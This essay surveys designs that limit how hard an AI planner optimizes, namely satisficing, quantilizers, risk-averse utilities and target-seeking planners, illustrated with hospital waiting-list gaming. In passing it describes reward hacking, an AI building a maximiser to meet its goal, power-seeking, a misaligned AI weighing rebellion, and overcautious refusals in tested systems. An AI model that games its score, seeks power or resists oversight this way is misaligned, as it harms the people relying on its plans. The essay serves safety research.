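# Limiting how hard an AI searches for plans, so that its proposals stay close to what people would propose

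## Why limit the search for plans

Limited search is a family of design proposals for AI systems that write plans. The designer restricts how hard the system searches so that its proposals stay fairly close to what competent people would propose. A planning system ordinarily looks for the highest-rated plan it can find, and the harder it looks, the less that plan tends to resemble anything a person would write. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also call this approach mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the field, gives the example of a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a system that optimizes harder keeps trying to raise its car-painting score by tiny amounts, by any means that works.

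### A generator, a score and a person who chooses

The proposals assume a system in which a *plan generator* produces candidate plans. The generator might be a language model that writes one plan after another, or a search program that assembles plans from smaller actions. The system ranks the candidates by a computable rating, the *proxy score*, and shows the top few to a person, who reads them and picks one. The person wants a plan with high *true value*, which is how good the plan would be by the full standards of the people concerned, including whatever the score leaves out. Nobody can compute true value directly, so the score stands in for it.

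Suppose a hospital in England asks such a system for a plan to cut its waiting times. The government's target is for 92% of patients to start planned treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Only about 65% of waits are currently that short, as Kirby (2026) reported in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*. Two obvious proxy scores are the predicted share of people on the list a year from now who will have waited less than 18 weeks, and the predicted length of the list. The true value of a plan also depends on whether patients get the treatment they need, whether the sickest go first, and whether the staff can sustain the plan.

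Among ordinary plans, those with higher scores mostly have higher true value too. Saturday operating sessions, for example, shorten the waiting list by treating people. But a hospital can also shorten the list by removing people without treating them, and English figures show how far the score and the true value can diverge. In *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, Watson and Fisher (2025) took each month's list, added new referrals, subtracted the pathways that hospitals reported as complete, and compared the result with the list that the health service published a month later. (A pathway is one patient's route from one referral to treatment.) The published list was consistently shorter, by an average of 244,578 pathways a month over the two years to March 2025, or about 3% of the whole list. The list fell in May 2025 even though hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every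 100 new referrals.

Many of these removals are proper. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) mentions duplicate entries and referrals to hospitals that do not carry out the procedure, and Watson and Fisher note that some patients had been treated without anyone recording it at the time. Hospitals also received £33 for each pathway they closed above an agreed baseline. Payments for checking the lists came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, according to government answers to members of parliament collected in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a record on the Office for Statistics Regulation's website. The public data do not show how many of the people removed still needed care. A planner that maximises the score would treat removing a duplicate and removing a patient in pain as equally good, because both shorten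 the list by the same amount.

Someone reading a plan to delete half the waiting list would presumably reject it, but other bad plans are harder to spot. In 2000, England set a target to bring down the longest waits, and hospitals met it partly by treating the longest waiters ahead of people with more urgent needs, according to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a review of health policy. A plan to treat people in the order they joined the queue sounds fair and improves the score, but it harms the patients who deteriorate fastest. A *hidden flaw* is a harmful feature that neither the score nor a quick human reading reveals, and hidden flaws are the main reason to limit the search.

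### How maximising a score picks out bad estimates

Even an unbiased score becomes misleading when someone uses it to pick the best plan. A plan reaches the top of a ranking partly because it is good and partly because the score happened to overrate it, and the overrating grows with the number of candidates. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the version that applies to any ranking by estimated value. In one of their examples, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

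Suppose the hospital's plans differ in how many weeks they take off the average wait, with a standard deviation of one week, and the forecasting error also has a standard deviation of one week. If both follow a normal distribution, the best-scoring of 100 plans is forecast to cut the wait by about 3.5 weeks more than an average plan, but actually cuts it by about 1.8 weeks more. For the best-scoring of 10,000 plans, the forecast advantage is about 5.4 weeks and the actual advantage is about 2.7.

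These numbers support an argument against limiting the search. The disappointment grows as the search widens, but the winner among 10,000 is still better than the winner among 100. A manager who knows the size of the errors can correct for them by halving every forecast. If the winner's curse were the only problem, the right response would be to discount the scores and search as hard as the budget allows.

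The case for a limit therefore rests on something stronger, Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to steer the system it describes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The mildest is the winner's curse, which the paper calls regressional. In the extremal variant, selection reaches plans for which the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. List length tracks care across the plans that hospitals normally try, but not for a plan that empties the list by redefining who belongs on it. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades or a hospital deletes pathways. In the adversarial variant, other agents respond to the measure for their own ends, as they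 may when each removal from the list earns a payment.

A target can work for a while before the measure stops tracking the goal. In 2009, New Zealand asked its hospitals to see, treat or discharge 95% of emergency patients within six hours. At the four hospitals studied in *New Zealand's emergency department target*, the reported length of stay kept falling through 2012. The total length of stay, which includes time in short-stay units, fell only until 2010. After that, the hospitals were largely moving patients into these units, where their time did not count toward the reported figure.

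El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour the strong form. Researchers who train language models call the harmful regime *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

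The hospital forecasts become dangerous if one plan in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that adds 20 weeks to its predicted benefit but makes patients worse off. A search through 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, so the score looks trustworthy. A search through 100,000 plans using the same score will include about ten of them, and they will take the top places. If the person sees a shortlist of five, all five will very probably be flawed, so it hardly matters which one the person picks.

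Checking the score against ordinary plans would not have exposed the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. The third output is the least acceptable but gets the highest rating. Rating and acceptability still correlate positively across everything the system normally produces, because the third output is so rare.

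Repairing the score also helps, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment, specifying a safe objective over outcomes would take an impractically large amount of information. The case for limiting search assumes that the score will stay imperfect.

### Measuring how far selection moves the output

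To limit selection, a designer needs a baseline to measure it against. The *base distribution* gives the probability that each plan would come up if nobody selected plans by score. Ideally, it matches what competent people would propose. Suppose that of 1,000 plans by experienced hospital managers, 600 add operating sessions, 390 send patients to hospitals with shorter queues, and 10 mainly purge the waiting list. The base probabilities are then 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

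Selection by score changes these probabilities, and *optimization strength* is how far it moves them. The *amplification factor* records the largest increase. Writing $P(x)$ for the base probability of plan $x$ and $Q(x)$ for its probability after selection,

$$A = \max_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose selection changes the three plans' probabilities from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The first two plans become about half as likely, and the third, the purge, becomes 50 times as likely, so the amplification factor is 50.

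*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over all the plans:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

It is zero when selection changes nothing. In the example it comes to $0.30 \ln 0.5 + 0.20 \ln 0.51 + 0.50 \ln 50$, or about 1.6 nats. (Nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms; the same quantity is 2.3 bits with logarithms to base 2.)

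The amplification factor and KL divergence can disagree badly about rare plans. If selection raises the probability of a disastrous plan from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other plans keep their relative proportions, the amplification factor is 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, which looks like almost no change. A small amplification factor, however, guarantees a small KL divergence, because KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the factor. A cap on the amplification factor is therefore the stricter limit. If managers propose a purge 1% of the time and the factor is at most 10, the system proposes one at most 10% of the time. KL divergence is easier to work with in training, and developers who tune language models on human feedback commonly use it as a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)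 describes.

Both numbers measure only how far the AI's proposals are from what people would propose. A shift towards brilliant plans raises them as much as an equal shift towards terrible ones, so a designer who caps either number gives up some plans of both kinds.

### Why plans that people would write might be safer

The first reason to limit the search is that people built and checked the score on ordinary cases, so that is where it can be expected to work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimization pushes a model's outputs into regions that its evaluator hardly saw in training, where the rating depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. Staying near the base distribution keeps the plans where there is some evidence that the score works.

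People also have experience with the kinds of plans they tend to propose. Hospitals have run Saturday sessions and sent patients to neighbouring hospitals many times, so managers know roughly how such plans fail. The anaesthetists may already be overstretched, for example, or patients may be unwilling to travel. These failures are mostly limited and visible. Managers have no such experience with kinds of plans that nobody has tried.

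Limiting the search also keeps plans easier for people to evaluate. A manager can judge a familiar plan by comparing it with similar ones, and can notice when a step is missing. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that people cannot trust their judgment of proposals that a system has heavily optimized to look good to them. If the score partly measures how convincing a plan is, a hard search looks for convincing plans, and the person reviewing them is no longer an independent check. They also observe that the gentler variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear first, and the extremal and adversarial ones only under stronger optimization, so good behavior under a weak search is little evidence of how a system will behave under a strong one.

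Marklund and colleagues add that great harm usually takes skill. In their example, an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software and acts at random would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. This is a better argument for restraint in general than for imitating people, who are much more competent than a random agent.

People also propose harmful plans. Without help from an AI, hospital managers treated patients who had waited a long time ahead of more urgent ones, and moved emergency patients into units where their waiting time was not counted. A human-like base distribution contains such flaws at roughly the human rate. The argument for staying near it is only that institutions have some practice in living with those flaws, not that the plans are safe.

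### The bet

A designer who limits the search is betting that the last part of the achievable score is worth less than the risk of pursuing it. The designer gives up the highest-scoring plans, some of them excellent, because their scores are the most likely to be wrong. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of one such design, acknowledges that choosing good but not maximally good strategies reduces the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks.

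It is hard to decide how much capability to give up. In Marklund and colleagues' model, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit as a matter of principle. These positions are compatible, but together they raise the uncomfortable possibility that a good limit exists and nobody knows where it is.

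The designs fall into four families:

- *Satisficing* accepts a plan that reaches a set threshold and stops looking for a better one.
- Sampling from the top fraction, as in the *quantilizer* of the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random among the best-scoring part of a human-like distribution.
- Softened or penalised selection still favours high scores but restrains the pull, for instance by drawing only a few candidates and keeping the best (*best-of-n*), or by charging the system for its KL divergence from the base distribution.
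- Restrictions on the plans themselves shorten the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the planner looks, or narrow the *scope*, which is the range of actions, resources and parts of the world that a plan may use or affect.

For each of these limits, we need to know whether it removes hidden flaws or only makes them rarer, so that a hospital that asks for enough plans will eventually adopt a bad one. We also need to know how much less useful it makes the plans, since people ask a machine for a plan largely because it might find one no manager would have thought of.

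## Stopping at a plan that is good enough

The simplest way to limit a search is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. A satisficer sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest result it will accept, and looks at options one at a time until it finds one that reaches that level.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research on the idea. It concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when people know the probabilities, but can be highly effective when they do not. A hospital that ranks plans by an unreliable score is closer to the case where the probabilities are unknown.

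### Choosing the aspiration level

Suppose a plan generator draws plans one at a time from the base distribution $P$ and stops at the first plan whose proxy score $s(x)$ reaches the level $t$. If a share $p$ of all plans reach the level, the search looks at $1/p$ plans on average. The probability that it returns plan $x$ is

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)}{p} \text{ if } s(x) \ge t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

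The amplification factor is therefore $1/p$. If one plan in ten reaches the required level, every acceptable plan becomes ten times as likely as before, including those with hidden flaws.

The level matters a lot in the hospital example from the previous section, where a hidden flaw added 20 weeks to the forecast of one plan in 10,000. The results below are for a search that stops at the first plan whose forecast beats the average plan's by a set number of weeks.

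| Level (weeks above average) | Plans examined, on average | Real benefit if the plan is sound (weeks) | Chance that the plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 3.5 | 150 | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3,300 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 4.1 | over 99.9% |

Setting a modest level for what counts as good enough gives a modest benefit and a small risk. If the level is set at eight weeks, almost no sound plan qualifies, so the search continues until it finds a flawed one that does. A satisficer with a very high level is therefore about as dangerous as a maximiser.

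If no plan at all reaches the level, the search never settles. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this problem in bandit tasks, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Their rule gives option $i$ the value

$$V_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - t),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on the option and $\bar r_i$ is its average payoff so far. Suppose a hospital has used its usual rota in 90% of past weeks, with a 60% success rate, and an experimental rota in 10% of them, with a 40% success rate. At a level of 50%, the usual rota gets 0.09 and the experimental one gets −0.01, so the hospital keeps the usual rota. At a level of 80%, the values are −0.18 and −0.04, and the rule switches to the worse rota because the hospital has less experience with it. In a search for plans, this habit would steer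 the generator away from familiar plans just when its target is unrealistic.

The obvious remedy is to lower the level. Shinriki and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting it in response to evidence reduced the agent's losses. The economist Reinhard Selten devised a more cautious procedure for handling several goals at once. The decision-maker raises the level for the most urgent goal when the options allow it, and lowers the level for a less important goal by one step when no option meets every level. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) builds this procedure into a small language model that vets the actions software agents propose. It also adds a floor for each goal, and the model rejects every option if each one falls below at least one floor.

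The full system refused all 80 test cases in which every proposed action was destructive, while a version that had to pick an action refused none. But a simpler model with an added "none of these" option also refused all 80, so Selten's procedure was not necessary for that result. The full system refused 29% of the cases that contained a safe option, compared with 12.5% for the simpler model. A plan generator that can return nothing is safer than one that must always return a plan, but people will find it less useful if it often returns nothing.

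### Which acceptable plan comes out

An aspiration level divides plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it does not determine which acceptable plan the system returns. The hospital managers in the earlier example propose extra sessions 60% of the time, transfers to other hospitals 39% of the time and a purge of the waiting list 1% of the time. If all three plans reach the level, a generator that draws from the managers' distribution and takes the first acceptable plan returns the purge 1% of the time. A generator that picks evenly among the three returns it a third of the time. One that tries the cheapest plans first will probably return it every time, because deleting records costs very little.

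A full maximiser also satisfies the rule of choosing a plan that is good enough, since the best-scoring plan reaches any level that some plan reaches. According to Arbital, at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. A programmer could write the maximising version without noticing the difference. A satisficer's safety therefore comes mostly from its search order or how it breaks ties, which the designer has to specify separately.

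### Ever surer success, and plans that build a maximiser

A designer might try to build the stopping point into the goal, but the system could still gain by doing more. Suppose the hospital's system gets a utility of 1 if the average wait falls by two weeks or more, and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing by cutting the wait further. But it cannot be certain of success, so its expected utility equals the probability of success, which can always go a little higher. Arbital's objection to capped utilities is that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. The hospital's system would have a reason to commandeer theatres in neighbouring towns even if the Saturday sessions were almost sure to be enough. If using more energy can always make success a little more likely, the highest-ranked plan uses all the energy available.

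The fix is to set the threshold on expected utility itself, so that any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable. The system then doesn't need to commandeer anything, but nothing stops it from doing so.

Delegation makes this permissiveness more worrying. One way to reach almost any level is to build a powerful optimizer and give it the job. A satisficer that can modify itself could reach its level by turning into a maximiser. A hospital planner could do something similar without modifying itself, by proposing that the hospital hand its bookings to a scheduling program with instructions to minimise the list. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is *reflectively consistent*, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it is not *reflectively stable*, because it can equally well approve of building a maximiser. (Arbital credits the quantilizer with lacking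 this indifference.)

Here too, how often this would happen depends on the order of search. A generator that draws from human-like plans would propose building a maximiser at most $1/p$ times as often as people do, whereas one that looks for the plan requiring the least effort might propose it constantly. Arbital suggests that if a plan creates something that optimizes, that optimizing should count against the plan's own limit, but treats stable mildness as an open problem.

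### Making further gains count for less

Another approach keeps the maximiser but changes what it maximises, so that each further gain adds less utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value money, computing power and other resources in this way. The recommended utility function for wealth $w$ is

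$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}.$$

The utility function $u(x) = 1 - e^{-\alpha x}$, where $x$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, has *constant absolute risk aversion*, so the AI's attitude to a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, a guaranteed $40 has a utility of 0.330, while a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, so the AI takes the $40. No amount of wealth gives a utility above 1.

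The purpose is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically unlimited resources, and that people have a 51% chance of honouring a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. It prefers the payment if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which holds once $x$ exceeds $100 \ln 51$, or about 393. Forethought gives the figure as $394, equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe.

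Diminishing utility does not set a stopping point, and it affects the choice of plan less than it might seem to. If one plan is forecast to cut waits by 20 weeks and another by 4, every increasing utility function ranks the first plan higher, however flat the curve becomes. The AI would still prefer the first plan if a hidden flaw had inflated its forecast. Concavity changes the choice only when the AI has to weigh a larger gain against a greater risk or the loss of something else it values. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% also increases expected utility whatever the shape of the curve. Diminishing utility would therefore not by itself stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished its task, though one reader of Forethought's newsletter hoped it would. The AI would hold back only if the extra certainty meant giving up enough of something else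 it valued.

Risk aversion has an advantage over satisficing in delegation. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function normally has a reason not to build a successor with a different one, because the successor's choices would be worse by the agent's own measure. Forethought also argues that sophisticated AIs would not reason their way out of risk-averse preferences. These preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and an agent that rejects each of a series of independent gambles also rejects the whole series, so repetition does not make it more willing to take risks.

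Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a risk-averse AI would still rebel if it were nearly certain of winning, and that it might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. They expect risk aversion to reduce the AI's usefulness only a little, because an employer can pay a risk-averse worker to take risks with the employer's money, as hedge funds do with their traders.

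Some evidence suggests that training can produce such preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. They then trained four open models to respond as each would if it were shown the description. The tests offered choices between gambles and also varied the format, for instance by placing the decision inside a longer piece of work. On these variations, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the suitably risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original test. On the two Gemma models, however, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also developed an unintended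 stronger preference for immediate rewards. The sums in these tests were hypothetical, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project called SatisfIA that gives an AI a range to aim for instead of a quantity to maximise. For example, a climate-managing AI might be asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP. The project calls such a range an *aspiration*. A satisficer accepts anything above a set level, so it can maximise and still succeed, whereas a system that aims for a particular value misses its target if it overshoots.

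In the simplest version, the target is the expected total of some quantity over the whole plan. The planner has a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It works backwards from the end of the plan to find the lowest and highest expected totals that each action still allows.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, which is the overall target if the action's range includes it and the nearest end of the range if not.
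3. It chooses one action whose target is at or below the overall target and one whose target is at or above it, and picks between them at random with probabilities that average out to the overall target.
4. After acting, it sees what happened and moves the target to the same relative position in the new range.

Suppose a hospital wants 12 extra operations on average. It can rent an operating theatre, ask a neighbouring hospital to lend one (with a 50% chance of success), or do nothing. With a theatre, it can run one, two or three sessions of ten operations each. Renting therefore gives an average of between 10 and 30 operations, asking between 5 and 15, and doing nothing gives none. Both renting and asking can average 12, so the planner can choose either.

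Suppose the planner asks the neighbour. The target of 12 is 70% of the way from 5 to 15. If the neighbour agrees, the new target is 70% of the way from 10 to 30, which is 24, and the planner runs two sessions with 60% probability and three with 40% probability. If the neighbour refuses, the target drops to zero. The average of 24 and zero is 12, as required.

If the initial target lies between the lowest and highest totals that the hospital can achieve, and the model predicts correctly, the procedure guarantees that the expected total equals the target. The proof works backwards through the plan, showing that each mixing and rescaling step preserves the average.

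A planner that meets its target on average can still be unsafe. It could toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize. For a target temperature, that would mean choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore relies on separate safety criteria to choose among the many ways of meeting a target. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, uses such criteria to choose the two candidate actions and widens the target from a single value to an interval. Possible criteria include how much a plan changes the world, how unusual the behavior is, and how much power the system holds at each step.

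*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For $d$ quantities, the algorithm starts from $d+1$ reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Any target that overlaps this shape is achievable. At each step, the algorithm selects one action by whatever safety criteria the designer likes, and one further action in the direction of each corner. It then picks one of these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the target and make the first action as likely as possible. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model, but the model must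 be finite and never return to an earlier state.

This arrangement depends heavily on the safety criteria. Arbital warns that a system trying as hard as possible to minimise its impact is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure, so choosing the plan that scores best on an imperfect safety measure could bring back the original problem. The target can also be the wrong one. For example, a hospital could meet a target for the length of its waiting list by deleting names.

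The project first tried, with limited success, to build agents that learn by trial and error to hit a target. These agents used versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. In one version, the agent aimed at every step for a point a fixed fraction of the way from the worst available action to the best. The reward rose in proportion to that fraction in a simple bandit task, but appeared to rise with its square in a boat-racing game, so the fraction did not reliably predict the reward.

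Another version passed a target along from step to step. It worked in bandit tasks but often failed in more complex ones. Early in training, the agents underestimated future rewards, so they started each episode by maximising and overshot the target. Later in training, they learned to avoid rewards near the end of an episode to bring the total back down. Such an agent can hit its target on average while still maximising for the first half of every task, which the target was supposed to prevent.

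Learning is harder for an agent with a target than for an ordinary Q-learner, because it needs accurate value estimates and not just a correct ranking of the actions. Subtracting each reward from the target worked better than the more principled rescaling. When the researchers trained the upper and lower estimates separately and for ten times as long, rescaling caught up in the bandit and boat-racing tasks but still performed poorly in an empty grid. Heitzig then switched to planning with a given model, which worked much better but assumes that someone can supply a good model.

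### Whether satisficers tend to seek power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise a more general objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency does not require maximising.

Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The character can turn left and die at once, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser turns right in four cases and left in two, because two of the three outcomes lie to the right. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 always has two to choose from. In two of the six cases, these are the cherry and the apple, so it always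 survives. In the other four, they are death and one of the fruits, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore never less likely than death, and is more likely in two cases.

The theorem generalises this count. A decision rule is *retargetable* if rearranging the utilities can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, as the two fruits are two copies of the single death, then for any utility function, the rearrangements that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least $n$ to 1. Since staying active and gaining resources usually leave more outcomes within reach, most rearrangements favour them. The result covers agents that satisfice, agents that choose the best of several random draws, and even agents that minimise utility.

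The theorem counts the goals produced by shuffling utilities among outcomes, but designers do not choose goals that way. It also makes the strong assumption that a satisficer picks uniformly among acceptable outcomes. Suppose instead that the satisficer draws from a human-like distribution in which 99% of plans end with the system shutting down as scheduled, and two other outcomes have a probability of 0.5% each. With the same six assignments and the same level, shutdown is acceptable in four cases, and the satisficer chooses it more than 99% of the time in those cases, so the count now favours shutdown by four to two.

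Heitzig gives a similar reply to this argument. He does not defend plain satisficers, and he agrees that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may be too common for a random choice to avoid. But he thought the counting argument assumed a uniform choice among policies, which his designs do not make. He also doubted that anyone had proved the broader claim that every scheme based on expected utility has this problem. Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of that claim for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This covers many rules that do not choose uniformly, so Heitzig's objection about uniform choice is too narrow. His designs still fall outside the theorem, because their safety criteria also depend on other features of a plan, including how much power it gives the system. The theorem does not settle whether those criteria prevent power-seeking.

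Philosophers have since questioned how much such results predict about real systems, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses two of them. David Thorstad argues that the formal results do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for almost any purpose but doubts that power is among them. For agents that maximise expected utility, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option may give more power over some outcomes and less over others, so we can't predict which the agent will prefer without knowing its goals. The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal, but a planner that can only book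 operating theatres is far from having that chance.

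## Sampling from the top fraction of human-like plans

The danger of a satisficer depends on how rare its acceptable plans are, which the designer usually doesn't know when setting the score a plan must reach. A quantilizer avoids this problem by fixing the share of human-like plans that count as acceptable, such as the best tenth or the best hundredth. The required score is then the lowest score in that group.

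Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper. MIRI presented it as a way to make satisficing precise and as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

### How a quantilizer picks a plan

The designer supplies a base distribution $P$ to draw plans from, a proxy score $s$, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The system then works as follows:

1. It draws a batch of plans from the base distribution, say 1,000.
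2. It ranks them by score.
3. It keeps the top fraction $q$, which is 100 plans if $q = 0.1$.
4. It picks one of these at random, giving each the same chance.

For the exact definition, let $t$ be the lowest score such that at most a share $q$ of all plans score above it. The quantilizer returns plan $x$ with probability

$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(x)}{q} & \text{if } s(x) > t, \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(x)}{q} \cdot \dfrac{q - P(s > t)}{P(s = t)} & \text{if } s(x) = t, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } s(x) < t. \end{cases}$$

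The middle line deals with plans that score exactly $t$, which share whatever probability is left over.

The hospital managers' three plans have base probabilities of 0.60 for extra sessions, 0.39 for transfers and 0.01 for the purge. Suppose the purge scores highest and extra sessions score lowest. At $q = 0.5$, the quantilizer proposes the purge 2% of the time, transfers 78% of the time and extra sessions 20% of the time. At $q = 0.1$, it proposes the purge 10% of the time and transfers 90% of the time. At $q = 0.01$, it always proposes the purge, because the purge alone fills the top 1%.

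A quantilizer with $q = 1$ imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can only choose plans the base distribution could produce.

Drawing and ranking plans takes a lot of computation when $q$ is very small, since the system must draw about $1/q$ plans to get one in the top fraction. If $q$ is one in a million, a designer would probably want the system to search for high-scoring plans directly. But it is much harder to make sure that such a search reaches all the plans in the top fraction with the right probabilities.

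### The limit on hidden harm

Plans above the cut-off become $1/q$ times as likely as they were, plans at the cut-off become at most $1/q$ times as likely, and plans below it have probability zero. The amplification factor is therefore at most $1/q$.

Now let $c(x)$ be any harm that the score leaves out. For example, it could be the amount by which a plan leaves patients worse off than no plan at all, with zero for plans that do no harm. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

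$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_x P(x)\,c(x).$$

The sum on the right is the expected harm from people's own proposals. A system that draws from the top 10% of plans does at most 10 times as much hidden harm on average as people would, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful or why, because the inequality holds for every nonnegative $c$.

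The limit holds exactly even for a finite batch. Each of the 1,000 drafts is plan $x$ with probability $P(x)$. Even a draft that makes the top 100 has only a 1-in-100 chance of being the final pick. Summed over all the drafts, the probability that the final pick is $x$ is at most $1{,}000 \times P(x)/100 = 10\,P(x)$.

Giving a manager several plans to choose from weakens the guarantee somewhat. If the system draws five plans from the top fraction, a particular flawed plan is up to five times as likely to be among them as with a single draw. If that plan is the most persuasive of the five, the manager may well pick it. The limit on what the hospital adopts then rises from $1/q$ to $5/q$.

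Demski and Garrabrant turn the inequality into a rule for choosing $q$. Suppose the score overrates managers' plans by 0.1 weeks on average, and the hospital will accept an average overestimate of half a week. It should then set $q$ to $0.1/0.5$, or 0.2. They point out that it is unclear where the designer would get a trustworthy base distribution or an estimate of the average error. They also worry that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

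### Why the choice has to be random

Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any strategy that keeps every possible hidden harm to at most $1/q$ times the human level.

To see why, let $R(x)$ be the probability that a strategy meeting this condition chooses plan $x$. Suppose the strategy made some plan $x^*$ more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. For a harm that is 1 for $x^*$ and 0 for every other plan, the expected harm would be $P(x^*)$ for people and $R(x^*)$ for the strategy. The strategy's expected harm would be more than $1/q$ times as high, which would break the condition. Every plan's probability is therefore capped at $P(x)/q$. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the best-scoring plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities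 add up to one.

The random draw matters because a system that always picks the same plan depends entirely on that plan being safe. If one of 10,000 equally likely plans would do 10,000 units of harm and the rest none, people choosing at random do one unit of harm on average. A system that always picks the top-scoring plan does 10,000 units if that plan is the bad one. A system that picks at random from the top 1,000 does at most ten units on average. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple is very probably fine, even though nobody has inspected it.

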